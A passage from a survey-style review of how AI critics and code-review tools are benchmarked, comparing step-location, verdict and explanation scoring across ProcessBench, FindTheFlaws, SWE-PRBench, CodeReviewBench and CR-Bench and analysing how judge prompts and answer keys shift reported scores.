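Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, which is reasonable for yes-or-no verdicts but much too high for locating the first error, because the responses average about nine steps. A critic that answered −1 (no error) half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would be right on 50% of sound responses and about 5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of roughly 10. Several critics that the paper describes as worse than guessing at this task therefore scored well above chance.

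### Missed errors and misplaced errors

ProcessBench's F1 gives a critic no credit for a flawed solution, whether the critic finds no error or objects to the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues call the first failure an under-critical mistake and the second inaccurate step identification. The difference matters in practice because a person warned about the wrong step at least knows to look again.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* measured both failures on 237 solutions to hard physics questions, 107 of which contained an error. Eight critics, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read each solution first without the correct final answer and then with it.

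| Result on flawed solutions | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named the first wrong step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named an earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Without the answer, critics rejected about 62% of the flawed solutions, but in more than half of those rejections they pointed to the wrong step. Giving them the answer raised the rejection rate by 22 points, but the rate at which they identified the right step rose by only 12. In many of the extra rejections, critics pointed to a step after the actual error. This would be expected if they noticed the wrong conclusion and worked backwards, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

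When a critic has the correct answer, its verdicts are a poor measure of how well it checks the argument. A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on these solutions, above the critics' average of 79.6%, but it would never locate an error.

On the science and logic problems of Sun and colleagues, current models fail in different ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right step in 51.3% of flawed solutions, named an earlier step in 24.3%, and missed the error or placed it too late in 24.4%. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 40.2%, named an earlier step in 41.7%, and missed the error or placed it too late in 18.1%.

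GPT-5.5 would therefore get credit for at least 81.9% of flawed solutions under the verdict rule, about twice its rate under the location rule. Kimi K2, an older open-weight model, missed errors or placed them too late twice as often as GPT-5.5, but it located slightly more errors correctly (41.8%). These tests ran without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's average F1 from 50.1 to 58.9 but barely changed Gemini's.

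Some of these differences come from how readily a critic objects. Zhou and colleagues changed this tendency in Qwen3-8B without retraining it. They recorded the model's activations just before paragraphs where it correctly rejected a wrong step, and just before paragraphs where it accepted one. Adding the average difference between the two sets to the activations at each paragraph break made the model stricter, and at the best setting it missed a third fewer errors. A similar adjustment toward leniency cut wrongful rejections of sound solutions by 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each adjustment improved one kind of accuracy but reduced the other.

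The adjusted critic was stricter, and its calculations changed as well as its verdicts. One flawed solution simplified x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 44. The original critic repeated the faulty arithmetic and approved the solution, whereas the adjusted critic recalculated and got the correct x + 59. A critic may therefore miss an error it could have found because it didn't check carefully.

Prompts can have a similar effect. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, two of them with sound solutions, Claude 3 Haiku's rejection rate on flawed solutions fell from 51.7% to 8.1%, and its rate of naming the right step fell from 17.2% to 2.3%. A location score from one prompt can badly understate a critic's ability to locate errors.

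### Which step is the first wrong one?

Every location score assumes that a flawed solution has one identifiable first wrong step. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. In the main study, physicists and a separate review by AI models chose the same step in 51.4% of the cases where both named one, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

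A short example shows how this can happen. Suppose a student has to find every real number x for which x² = 3x, and writes:

1. Divide both sides by x.
2. This gives x = 3.
3. So 3 is the only solution.

The student has lost the solution x = 0. One annotator might mark step 1 as the error, because dividing by x is not allowed when x is zero. Another might read the first two steps as covering only non-zero x and mark step 3, the first statement that is definitely false. A critic that explains the lost solution perfectly could therefore pass or fail depending on which annotator's label is used.

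Benchmarks have different rules for deciding which step contains the first error. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the last step when a proof leaves out a case, because no written step contains the omission. They also count an unjustified leap as an error. The physics study doesn't count a plausible claim as false just because its justification is missing, but it does count a false claim as an error even if the solution later corrects it. If a proof has an unjustified leap at step 3 and a false equation at step 6, the first error is step 3 under Pandit and colleagues' rules and can be step 6 under the physics study's rules.

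Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a wrong step may look acceptable given everything before it and cause a visible problem only when later steps use it. A critic that reads forwards and stops at the first step it can't accept will then name the later step. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next, then searches for the step that best explains the failure. Under the location rule, a critic that stops at the visible contradiction scores the same as one that notices no error.

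The earliest error is also not always the most important. The physics annotators worked from an example in which step 2 misreads the height an object falls from, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The answer key lists step 2, but someone trying to find out why the final number is wrong would probably care more about step 7.

Step boundaries are also arbitrary. If the student had written the three lines above as a single step, every critic that rejected the solution would have located the error. Sun and colleagues found that different models wrote steps of very different sizes, some incomplete and some combining several pieces of reasoning, so they had Qwen3-32B insert new paragraph breaks before annotation. This made the steps more uniform, but another model might have divided the solutions differently and changed the scores.

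Accepting answers within one step of the key looks like an easy remedy, but it also makes guessing easier. In the physics study, without the reference answer, this tolerance raised the critics' location rate by 11.1 points. It would have raised the rate for randomly placed objections by 13.6 points. To correct for guessing, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses

skill = (L − C)/(1 − C)

where L is the location rate and C is the rate expected from random placement. Skill was 0.199 for exact answers and 0.201 with the tolerance, so the critics were not usually just one step off.

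Ambiguity explains only part of the low scores. On the 19 physics solutions where the physicists, the AI review and the final key all chose the same step, critics still named it only 38.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% on all flawed solutions. These errors may also have been easier to find.

### The case for scoring a step number

A program can apply the location rule instantly and always get the same result, which is a strong practical argument for using it. Checking a reason requires a person or another model. When Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to check reasons, it agreed with human judgments 82% of the time and tended to be too lenient.

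GPT-4-Turbo's leniency also varied between critics. It accepted 8% more of GPT-4's reasons than people did, 40% more of the specially trained Llama 2's, and the same number of GPT-3.5's. Uneven leniency like this can shift a comparison between critics, a risk that doesn't arise when scoring only compares two step numbers. The same problem arises when grading critics' reasons on FindTheFlaws, which supplies experts' explanations of errors in science problems.

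Making the answer key still takes a lot of human time. In Hard2Verify, an annotator took 90 minutes on average to grade one response, and each review took another 63 minutes. But once the key exists, evaluators can score any number of critics without further human work. This saves even more work in training, where a critic may need a score for each of many thousands of answers.

A correct step number is better evidence of a correct reason for some critics than for others. Among answers that named the right step, people accepted 82% of GPT-4's reasons, 56% of Claude 2's and 30% of the trained Llama 2's. An evaluator could therefore score every step number automatically and, for each critic, have people read the reasons in a random sample of the answers that named the right step. If a critic named the right step in half of the flawed solutions and 80% of the sampled reasons were correct, it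 would get both right in an estimated 40% of the flawed solutions. People could also read a sample of the answers that named a different step, to estimate how often the critic explained a real error but disagreed with the answer key about where it began.

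## FindTheFlaws: flagging a flawed solution versus explaining its flaw

An evaluator who wants to score a critic's reasons as well as its step numbers needs an expert's explanation of each flaw and a way to compare the critic's explanation with it. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to supply expert explanations for problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar modelled on formal logic. They posted a preprint in March 2025 and published a revised version, with newer models and some different baselines, in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

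### Five datasets and two scores

Experts marked some items as ambiguous or otherwise unreliable. The evaluations use the rest:

- Adversarial MedQA has 222 model-written solutions to medical exam questions, 160 of them flawed.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to very hard science questions. Experts wrote the flawed ones.
- Modified TheoremQA has 95 correct and 95 flawed solutions to mathematical questions, all generated by models.
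- Python650 has 1,266 items built around short programs, with model-written arguments that a program is right or wrong and experts' comments on those arguments.
- CELS has model-written answers about law, Lojban and surgery. Experts judged them one sentence at a time, 4,022 sentences in all.

The flaws in Adversarial MedQA are natural, while those in GPQA Diamond Plus are planted. Recchia and colleagues focused on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. So, as with the physics solutions, a critic that knows the right answer can reject a flawed solution without finding the faulty step.

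Each critic reads a question and a solution, labels the solution "CORRECT" or "FLAWED", and describes any errors. Recchia and colleagues compute two scores from this output. "Match" applies the verdict rule. "Error-grading" applies an explanation rule to the flawed solutions only. Another model decides whether the critic's description and the expert's identify the same error. On the science and mathematics sets, the critic must identify the first error, so the disputes over where an error begins affect this score too.

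The main charts report match as an F1 score that treats correct solutions as the positive class. This inflates the score of a critic that never objects, which would get 0.67 on GPQA Diamond Plus, 0.44 on Adversarial MedQA and 0.81 on the surgery sentences. The share of flawed solutions that the critic flagged, which the preprint's appendix lists as "specificity", is more useful for comparison with error-grading.

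### Flagged and explained

These are the preprint's results on GPQA Diamond Plus. The last column assumes that no critic earned credit for explaining a flaw in a solution it had labelled correct.

| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Flaw explained | Explained, as a share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 56% |
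| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 46% |

Every model explained far fewer flaws than it flagged, with drops of 27 to 42 points. These drops are much larger than the 95% margin of error on each explanation score, which is about seven points for a sample of 191 solutions. On explanation, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored clearly higher than GPT-4o and Llama, but their own scores are too close to rank one above the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on flagging but came third on explanation. It trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12 points, which is probably a real difference even though their intervals just overlap, and o3-mini by 8 points, which could be chance.

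The comparison is cleaner on Adversarial MedQA, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 78.8% of the 160 flawed solutions and o3-mini flagged 78.1%, a difference of one solution. But o3-mini explained 66.2% of the flaws (106), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only 54.4% (87). These intervals also overlap, and the 12-point gap is only slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce. It is still decent evidence that two critics with nearly the same detection rate can differ in how often they find the expert's error.

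Recchia and colleagues instead point to GPT-4o, which did about as well as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 on match for GPQA Diamond Plus but worse on error-grading. They take this as a sign that recognizing an error and explaining it are distinct abilities. Much of the gap has a simpler explanation that the F1 score doesn't show. GPT-4o's rate of flagging flawed solutions was 21 points lower than o3-mini's, and a critic is unlikely to explain a flaw in a solution it has approved. Among the flawed solutions it did flag, GPT-4o explained about the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

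The F1 scores also say something about false alarms. With equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions,

F1 = 2r/(r + 2 − s)

where r is the share of correct solutions that the critic clears and s is the share of flawed solutions that it flags. The best F1 of any model on GPQA Diamond Plus in the AAAI version is 0.799. A critic with s = 0.958 can score no higher than that only if r is at most 0.69. So unless their results changed between the two versions, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each flagged at least 31% of the correct solutions.

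Some of their correct verdicts may therefore have been lucky. If o3-mini had noticed only the 61.8% of flaws that it explained, and had objected to the remaining flawed solutions at a false alarm rate of 31%, it would have flagged about 74% of the flawed solutions. It flagged 96%, so unless its false alarm rate was much higher, it was usually reacting to something that the correct solutions lacked. It may have noticed the wrong final answer without finding the cause, or found a real error but described it differently from the expert.

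### How much of the drop is disagreement

Recchia and colleagues tested how often two descriptions of the same flaw match by giving a model both the correct and flawed solutions and asking it to describe the first error. This is much easier than criticizing the flawed solution without seeing the correct one, but on GPQA Diamond Plus the matcher accepted only 73.8% of the descriptions as naming the expert's error.

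This baseline divides o3-mini's 34-point drop into two parts. The 22 points between its flagging rate and the baseline could come from disagreement about which error is first, vague descriptions or the matcher. The other 12 points are better evidence that the critic failed, because a model given the correct solution found the expert's error at the baseline rate.

But 73.8% isn't a firm upper limit, because the model that produced it could make mistakes too. In the AAAI version, o3 did the same job and reached 78.5%. With that figure, o3-mini's drop divides into two nearly equal parts of about 17 points each.

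The AAAI version lists the best explanation score on each dataset beside a baseline. The baselines are of very different kinds.

| Dataset | Best model | Baseline | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% | one clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% | o3 with both solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% | o3 with both solutions |
| Python650, all flawed arguments | 76.8% | 59.6% | human expert |
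| Python650, right conclusion only | 40.1% | 26.4% | human expert |
| CELS Law | 81.9% | 58.7% | human expert |
| CELS Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | one expert |
| CELS Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | majority of three clinicians |

Recchia and colleagues report that o3 led on the medical and science sets. On GPQA Diamond Plus it scored 69.1% as a critic and 78.5% when it could see the correct solution, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Most of the flaws it failed to explain may therefore be ones where it would also have disagreed with the expert after seeing the answer. On Modified TheoremQA it scored 87.4% as a critic, and the gap was only three points. Reporting the critic scores without these baselines would make o3 look far worse at explaining errors in science than in mathematics, but much of the difference may come from how easily two readers can agree on the error.

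The human baselines aren't upper bounds on performance. The best model more than doubled the clinician's score on Adversarial MedQA. Several clinicians had contributed to that dataset's answer key, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a group of clinicians might have done better than one. A human score can be low because the flaws are hard to find, because the experts disagree about them, or both. Having two experts explain each flaw after seeing the correct solution would help separate these causes, since neither would have to find the error unaided.

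One model did all the matching, but it isn't clear which. Recchia and colleagues call it Claude 3.5 Sonnet but give the version identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The preprint is also inconsistent about which model produced the baselines. Both Claude models were among the critics, so whichever one did the matching graded its own explanations. If it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a slight bias toward its own wording could account for its lead of less than four points over o3-mini on GPQA Diamond Plus.

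### Right conclusion, wrong reasoning

In part of Python650, the critic receives a programming problem, a program, and an argument about whether the program is correct. It has to judge the argument and explain what is wrong with it.

A harder subset contains only arguments that reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. Critique B of the averaging function would fit here because it is right that the function is faulty but blames integer division. A second reviewer who only confirms that the function is faulty would let B pass. To earn credit, the reviewer has to point out that the division operator is fine and the divisor is wrong.

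Experts gave the reference explanation only 26.4% of the time on this subset, compared with 59.6% on the full set of flawed arguments. The best model fell from 76.8% to 40.1%. (The AAAI version prints an interval of 74.1% to 86.7% beside that 40.1%, apparently copied from the medical row. With about 300 arguments, the margin should be roughly six points either way, which keeps the model above the experts.)

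Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both models and annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the correct conclusion. This is a problem whenever one critic checks another, because a checker has less reason to look for a false explanation when the conclusion is correct. But the experts' low score also suggests that some of these arguments have several faults, or faults that are hard to identify precisely, so 40.1% probably understates how often the best model made a valid objection.

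### Do correct verdicts generalize without correct reasons?

Recchia and colleagues have a larger reason for wanting explanations scored. They argue that a judge can reach correct verdicts through a shortcut that works on today's test problems but may fail on harder ones. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a judge is finding errors or relying on the shortcut. They make a similar point about debate, where worse verdicts on harder questions could mean that judges are simply struggling or that debaters are winning with bad arguments. Researchers would need a record of the true flaws to tell which.

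*Judging the Justification* (2026) contains an example of such a shortcut. Two AI judges correctly preferred response A to response B, which contained a conversion error. One judge identified the error. The other accepted B's faulty figure of "about 5 minutes" as correct and preferred A largely for its presentation. The second judge might well have chosen B if it had been better presented.

FindTheFlaws doesn't test whether this happens as problems get harder. Its datasets differ in subject, author and type of flaw as well as in difficulty, and no critic was trained on easy problems and then tested on hard ones.

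*Confirmation bias*, which has the same first two authors as FindTheFlaws, reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered more accurately than people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, the 399 conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the person answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. Accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing further. The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

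That strategy can beat both partners without any checking. Suppose a person is sure of 20% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 76%. The advantage disappears once a better model also knows everything the person knows, and the person has never learned to spot the model's mistakes.

This fits Recchia and colleagues' argument well but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. In the experiment's other task, people answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish reading, and the number of turns had no significant relationship with accuracy. Prior knowledge would have been of little use on that task, so the gains there need another explanation.

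Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using models that choose the better of two responses. They broke human experts' reasons for each choice into a checklist, then measured how much of it a model's own reasons covered. Each model reason could match only one human reason, and each model could list only a fixed number, such as five, so models couldn't raise their scores by listing more. o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's coverage was almost 50% lower. In one comparison of advertising slogans, both models chose correctly. o3 pointed out that the losing slogans broke a length limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and layout and matched none of the four human reasons.

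Wang and colleagues then trained judges with the reward

R = R_reasons × R_verdict

where R_verdict is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. R_reasons is higher when the model gives more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. For example, if the checklist has four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, R_reasons is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches come third and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/5)/4 = 0.18. A judge with excellent reasons and the wrong verdict gets nothing.

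Judges trained this way beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 3 points on one separate benchmark and 7 on another, both of which score only verdicts. Training on verdicts alone also made the judges' reasons drift further from the human ones. Training on reasons therefore improved verdicts on new material, as Recchia and colleagues would predict, but it is less certain why. A checklist of reasons carries much more information than a single right-or-wrong verdict, so the judges may have improved because they got more feedback per example, whether or not they had been using shortcuts before.

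*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) measured the gap between verdicts and reasons for newer models on advanced mathematical proofs, where it might be expected to widen if shortcuts fail on harder problems. When critics also had to give the right reason and location, the average share of invalid proofs they were credited with rejecting fell by 12.3 points. The drops on GPQA Diamond Plus were much larger, but the results aren't directly comparable because the proof critics rejected fewer flawed works to begin with. The best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected and explained only 55.8% of the invalid proofs. Developers have started to train critics against giving wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof checker whose training included a check on whether the issues it reported were real.

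*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, suggests that verdicts are a better guide than Recchia and colleagues' argument might imply, at least for ranking models. The judges that agreed most with human verdicts also tended to cover more of the human reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so an evaluator who only wants to know which judge is better may often get the same answer from either score. The correlation is much less useful to someone who plans to act on the explanations. When a judge's verdict was wrong, annotators found that 87% of its rationales argued for that verdict and only 2% pointed to the right one. A reader who checked only whether the reasons supported the conclusion would have accepted most of the mistakes.

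## Code review benchmarks: strict and lenient definitions of a hit

Code review is one of the main commercial uses of AI critics. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, and the critic comments on the diff, the list of lines added and removed. The evaluator then decides whether any comment is a hit, meaning it matches a known problem. Current benchmarks define a hit in very different ways.

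### Five definitions

- Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, uses comments that human reviewers wrote on real pull requests as the answer key. An AI comment is a hit only if it meets four conditions. It must identify a specific issue, a human must have identified the same underlying issue, both comments must concern the same file or functional area, and both must lead to the same kind of code change.
- Greptile, which sells one of the tools it tests, published a set of 50 pull requests in 2025. It credits a tool only for a comment on the relevant line that explains the bug's impact.
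- Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compare five models. (This is a different Kumar.) A comment is a hit if it names the right file, falls within five lines of the known bug and has a compatible type, such as "bug" for a logic error. If the file is right but the line or type is wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 decides and can give half credit. Raj works for VibeOps, which makes a review tool, and all five models used that tool's prompt.
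- Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, look at what developers did after a tool reviewed their code. A comment is a hit if it raises substantially the same concern as a later fix, and partial overlap is enough. Most of the team works for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two members work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks.
- *CR-Bench-v2* has one known bug per pull request. Its standard rule accepts any comment that "identifies or relates to" that bug.

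Critique B of the averaging function, which points to the right line but blames integer division, would get different results under these rules. It fails Kumar's fourth condition because it would lead the programmer to change the division operator instead of the divisor. It passes in the five-model comparison, which scores the file, line and type but not the explanation. It might also pass Greptile's rule if it correctly said that the function returns the wrong average, because that rule covers the bug's impact but not its cause. Under the other two rules, the result depends on how generously the judge interprets "partial overlap" or "relates to".

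Zhang and colleagues write that vendors' own evaluations consistently rank the vendor's tool first. A vendor's benchmark is therefore weak evidence about competing tools, however strict its scoring rule is.

### When the scoring departs from the written rule

Kumar's fourth condition rejects many of the same comments as an explanation rule would, because a reviewer who misdiagnoses a bug usually asks for the wrong change. But it can also reject a correct diagnosis, since two reviewers may agree about a bug and propose different repairs.

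Kumar tested eight models, all now behind the frontier. Given little more than the diff, they found 21% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. Kumar didn't score the same comments under a looser rule, so we can't tell how many hits the four conditions ruled out.

The scoring procedure may also count hits that don't meet all four conditions. After a judge model applies the conditions, a program compares the remaining AI comments with the human comments that still have no match. It scores each pair by text similarity, adds 0.15 if both comments concern the same file, and discards pairs that score below 0.30. Two comments on the same file can therefore match with a text similarity of only 0.15. The description of the procedure implies that these extra matches count as detections. Kumar chose the cutoff because no pair below it was a true match in a check of 30 comments, but this doesn't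 show that the pairs above it are true matches.

The design also limits scores because the prompt asks each model for four to six issues per pull request, and each issue can match only one human comment. A model that lists six issues can find at most 24% of the problems in a pull request with 25 human comments.

The scoring rule may have contributed to one of the main results of the five-model comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.847 on small programs with planted bugs but only 0.066 on real bug fixes, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests exaggerate ability by an order of magnitude. But half of the synthetic diffs were about five lines or shorter, so almost any comment on the right file fell within five lines of the bug. For the real fixes, a program built the answer key from the lines developers changed, which can include cleanup as well as the bug. The same model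 scored 0.364 on 50 other real pull requests, for which people wrote the answer key. Real code is probably harder to review, but the tenfold gap overstates the difference.

Kumar and colleagues also report that recall fell from 29.3% to 22.6% when they combined Haiku's findings with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model. Adding findings can't lower recall under a single scoring rule, because the combined list keeps everything Haiku found, so they appear to have switched rules partway through.

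A possible explanation is in the paper's breakdown by programming language, which lists 61 hits for Haiku instead of the 92 behind the headline figure, giving a recall of about 17.5%. The lower count probably leaves out the hits that the judge added. If the combined list was scored the same way, adding Sonnet raised recall by about five points and F1 from about 0.28 to 0.33. The paper's own data would then contradict its advice against combining models.

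Whether Haiku or Sonnet scores higher also depends on how much each bug counts. Haiku leads on ordinary F1, 0.365 to 0.343. Kumar and colleagues calculated a version in which a critical bug counts eight times as much as a minor one, and Sonnet leads on that version, 0.543 to 0.485.

### Hits based on what developers fix

Zhang and colleagues collect reviews from public GitHub projects every day. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the suggestions in each review and the problems the developer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion. A correct comment therefore lowers precision if the developer ignores it, and a bug that nobody notices affects neither score.

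They also tried a stricter judge, which gives credit only when the later change responds directly to the comment, in the same file or a closely related area, and there is evidence that the comment prompted it. On 172 pull requests, the two judges' average scores differed by less than 0.01, but in 18% of cases the judges disagreed about whether a suggestion had led to a change. The stricter rule alone would have lowered the average, but this judge also works from the raw comments and code changes instead of the extracted lists, so it gave credit in some cases where the main judge had not.

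Human experts repeated 125 of the main judge's matching decisions. They were unsure about 14 and agreed with the judge on 85.6% of the rest. The judge had given credit in nine of the 14 unsure cases, so it seems to give credit for partial overlap in many cases that people find hard to decide.

Changing the answer key had a much larger effect than changing the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared their live results, which were based on what developers fixed, with a test on Greptile's 50 pull requests, where experts had listed the issues. Across the 11 tools in both, the rank correlation was 0.69 for precision and 0.53 for recall, but −0.05 for F1. A tool's F1 rank in one test therefore did not predict its F1 rank in the other.

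Developers choose which issues to fix, while the experts tried to list every issue. As a result, tools had higher precision than recall in the live data and, on average, lower precision than recall on the experts' list. With only 11 tools, all these correlations are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the precision correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94.

### CR-Bench-v2: nine systems and three judges

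The main test uses 174 bugs from a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects and the patches that fixed them. The team, at the software company Nutanix, traced each patch back to the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines and kept the bug only if there was exactly one such pull request. The critic reviews that earlier pull request.

Four models each reviewed the code in two ways, making eight systems. In the single-pass version, the model wrote one review. In the self-reflection version, it reread its review, looked for bugs it had missed and revised. The ninth system was Google's Gemini Code Assist.

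Three judge models sorted the same comments into hits, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. The detection rate is the share of pull requests with at least one hit, so it is a mention rule like the one in the CriticGPT study. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that are hits or valid suggestions.

The best systems detected about a third of the known bugs. Averaged over the three judges, GPT-5-mini with self-reflection detected 33.7% and GPT-5.2 with self-reflection detected 33.0%. GPT-5.2 scored four points higher than GPT-5-mini when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, but about three points lower with the other two judges.

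Gemini Code Assist ranked third of the nine on usefulness, at 78.0%, but eighth on detection, at 8.1%. Someone could sample its comments and find most of them sensible without learning that it had missed more than 90% of the known bugs.

A detection rate of one third may understate what the models can do. The four reviewing models saw only the diff, title and description, and some of the bugs they missed may have been impossible to find from that material. The team used a model to remove such bugs, but it read the later patch instead of the original pull request, and its prompt defined a preventable bug broadly, as incorrect behavior that an earlier change had introduced. There is no human score for comparison.

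The judges agreed more on which method scored higher than on the scores themselves. All three gave self-reflection a higher detection rate than a single pass for every model, although only 8 of the 12 gains were statistically significant. Their usefulness ratings varied widely. GPT-5.4 rated as useful 81.7% of the single-pass comments from GPT-OSS 20B, the weakest model, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 25.9% of them as useful.

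### Strict and lenient prompts

The team also had each judge score the same comments from GPT-5.2's reviews under both a strict and a lenient prompt. The strict prompt has the judge check whether a comment describes the same defect, edge case, incorrect behavior or logical flaw. The lenient prompt instructs the judge to be generous and credit comments that are meaningfully related.

| Judge | Prompt | Detection, single pass | Detection, self-reflection | Useful, single pass | Useful, self-reflection |
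|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Balanced | 26.4% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict | 25.9% | 32.8% | 38.2% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lenient | 27.0% | 32.2% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Balanced | 31.0% | 34.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 24.7% | 32.2% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lenient | 23.6% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Balanced | 29.3% | 32.2% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
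| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Strict | 21.8% | 30.5% | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Lenient | 26.4% | 29.3% | 15.4% | 43.8% |

The lenient prompt was often not the most generous. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it gave the lowest detection rate of the three prompts and cut usefulness from 99.1% to 35.4% for single-pass reviews. Its wording may explain why. The prompt makes the judge work out what issue the comment describes before deciding whether it matches, which may lead to a more careful comparison. It also doesn't define "valid suggestion" or "noise", so each judge has to supply its own definitions.

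Detection depends much less on the prompt and judge than usefulness does. For the single-pass reviews, detection ranged from 21.8% to 31.0% and usefulness from 15.4% to 99.1%. The judges could compare each comment with a description of the known bug, but they had no such reference for deciding whether other comments were worth making.

Self-reflection did better in all nine rows on both measures, so the direction of this comparison is fairly secure, but the size of the detection gain varied from about 3 points to almost 9. Comparing results from different rows can also reverse the order. A single-pass review scored by GPT-5.4 with the balanced prompt gets 31.0%, which is higher than self-reflection scored by DeepSeek V4 Flash with either of the other prompts. Someone comparing detection rates from two papers with different judges could make this mistake without noticing.

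Three expert developers sorted 60 comments into the same three groups, and pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments, so their labels don't establish the right level either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, matched the majority label on 71.7%. Its most common disagreement was labeling a hit as a valid suggestion, which would make the measured detection rates slightly too low. All 60 comments came from GPT-5.2 with self-reflection, so this check doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on comments from other systems.

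### Why the first CR-Bench paper found more noise

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reached a different conclusion about self-reflection. It reported that pushing an agent to find more bugs also made it produce more noise, while the later paper reports gains in both detection and usefulness. Two of the models and one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appear in both papers, so we can compare the results directly.

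| Model and method | Detection, March | Detection, version 2 | Useful, March | Useful, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 26.4% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 32.8% | 32.2% | 66.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 21.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 27.6% | 28.2% | 47.7% | 78.5% |

Detection barely changed, and neither did the usefulness of single-pass reviews. The reversal comes entirely from reviews with self-reflection, whose usefulness rose by 23 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 points for GPT-5-mini.

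The definition of noise changed. In March, the judge's prompt defined it as a comment that is incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable. The balanced prompt in version 2 keeps those words but adds an instruction to choose noise only for comments that are annoying or unhelpful, and to call all others valid. A judge following this instruction could call a comment valid when it is wrong but harmless.

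The team almost certainly generated new reviews as well, because the March scores imply that GPT-5.2 with self-reflection wrote about 1,120 comments, whereas *CR-Bench-v2* reports about 1,600.

The new reviews seem to explain most of the reversal better than the looser definition of noise does. A looser definition should have helped single-pass reviews too, but their scores hardly moved. Self-reflection also kept its lead in version 2 when the same judge used the strict prompt, which counts incorrect analysis as noise. Neither point is conclusive, because the looser definition may have favored the kinds of comment that self-reflection adds. The second paper doesn't discuss the change in results, but running both prompts on both sets of reviews would show which explanation is right.

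The March paper also reported precision, which the second paper drops. Pereira and colleagues counted only hits on the known bug as correct, and no system scored above 5.1%. GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,320 single-pass comments on 174 pull requests with one known bug each, so its precision would have been only about 13% even if it had found every bug with one comment each. A low score is therefore a poor measure of how many comments were wrong, and some of the comments counted as incorrect may have identified real bugs that the answer key doesn't list.

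### Scoring by shared words

Older tests often avoided judges by measuring how many words a critic's comment shared with a human's. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers and lists poorly matched or uncalibrated metrics among the field's main weaknesses.

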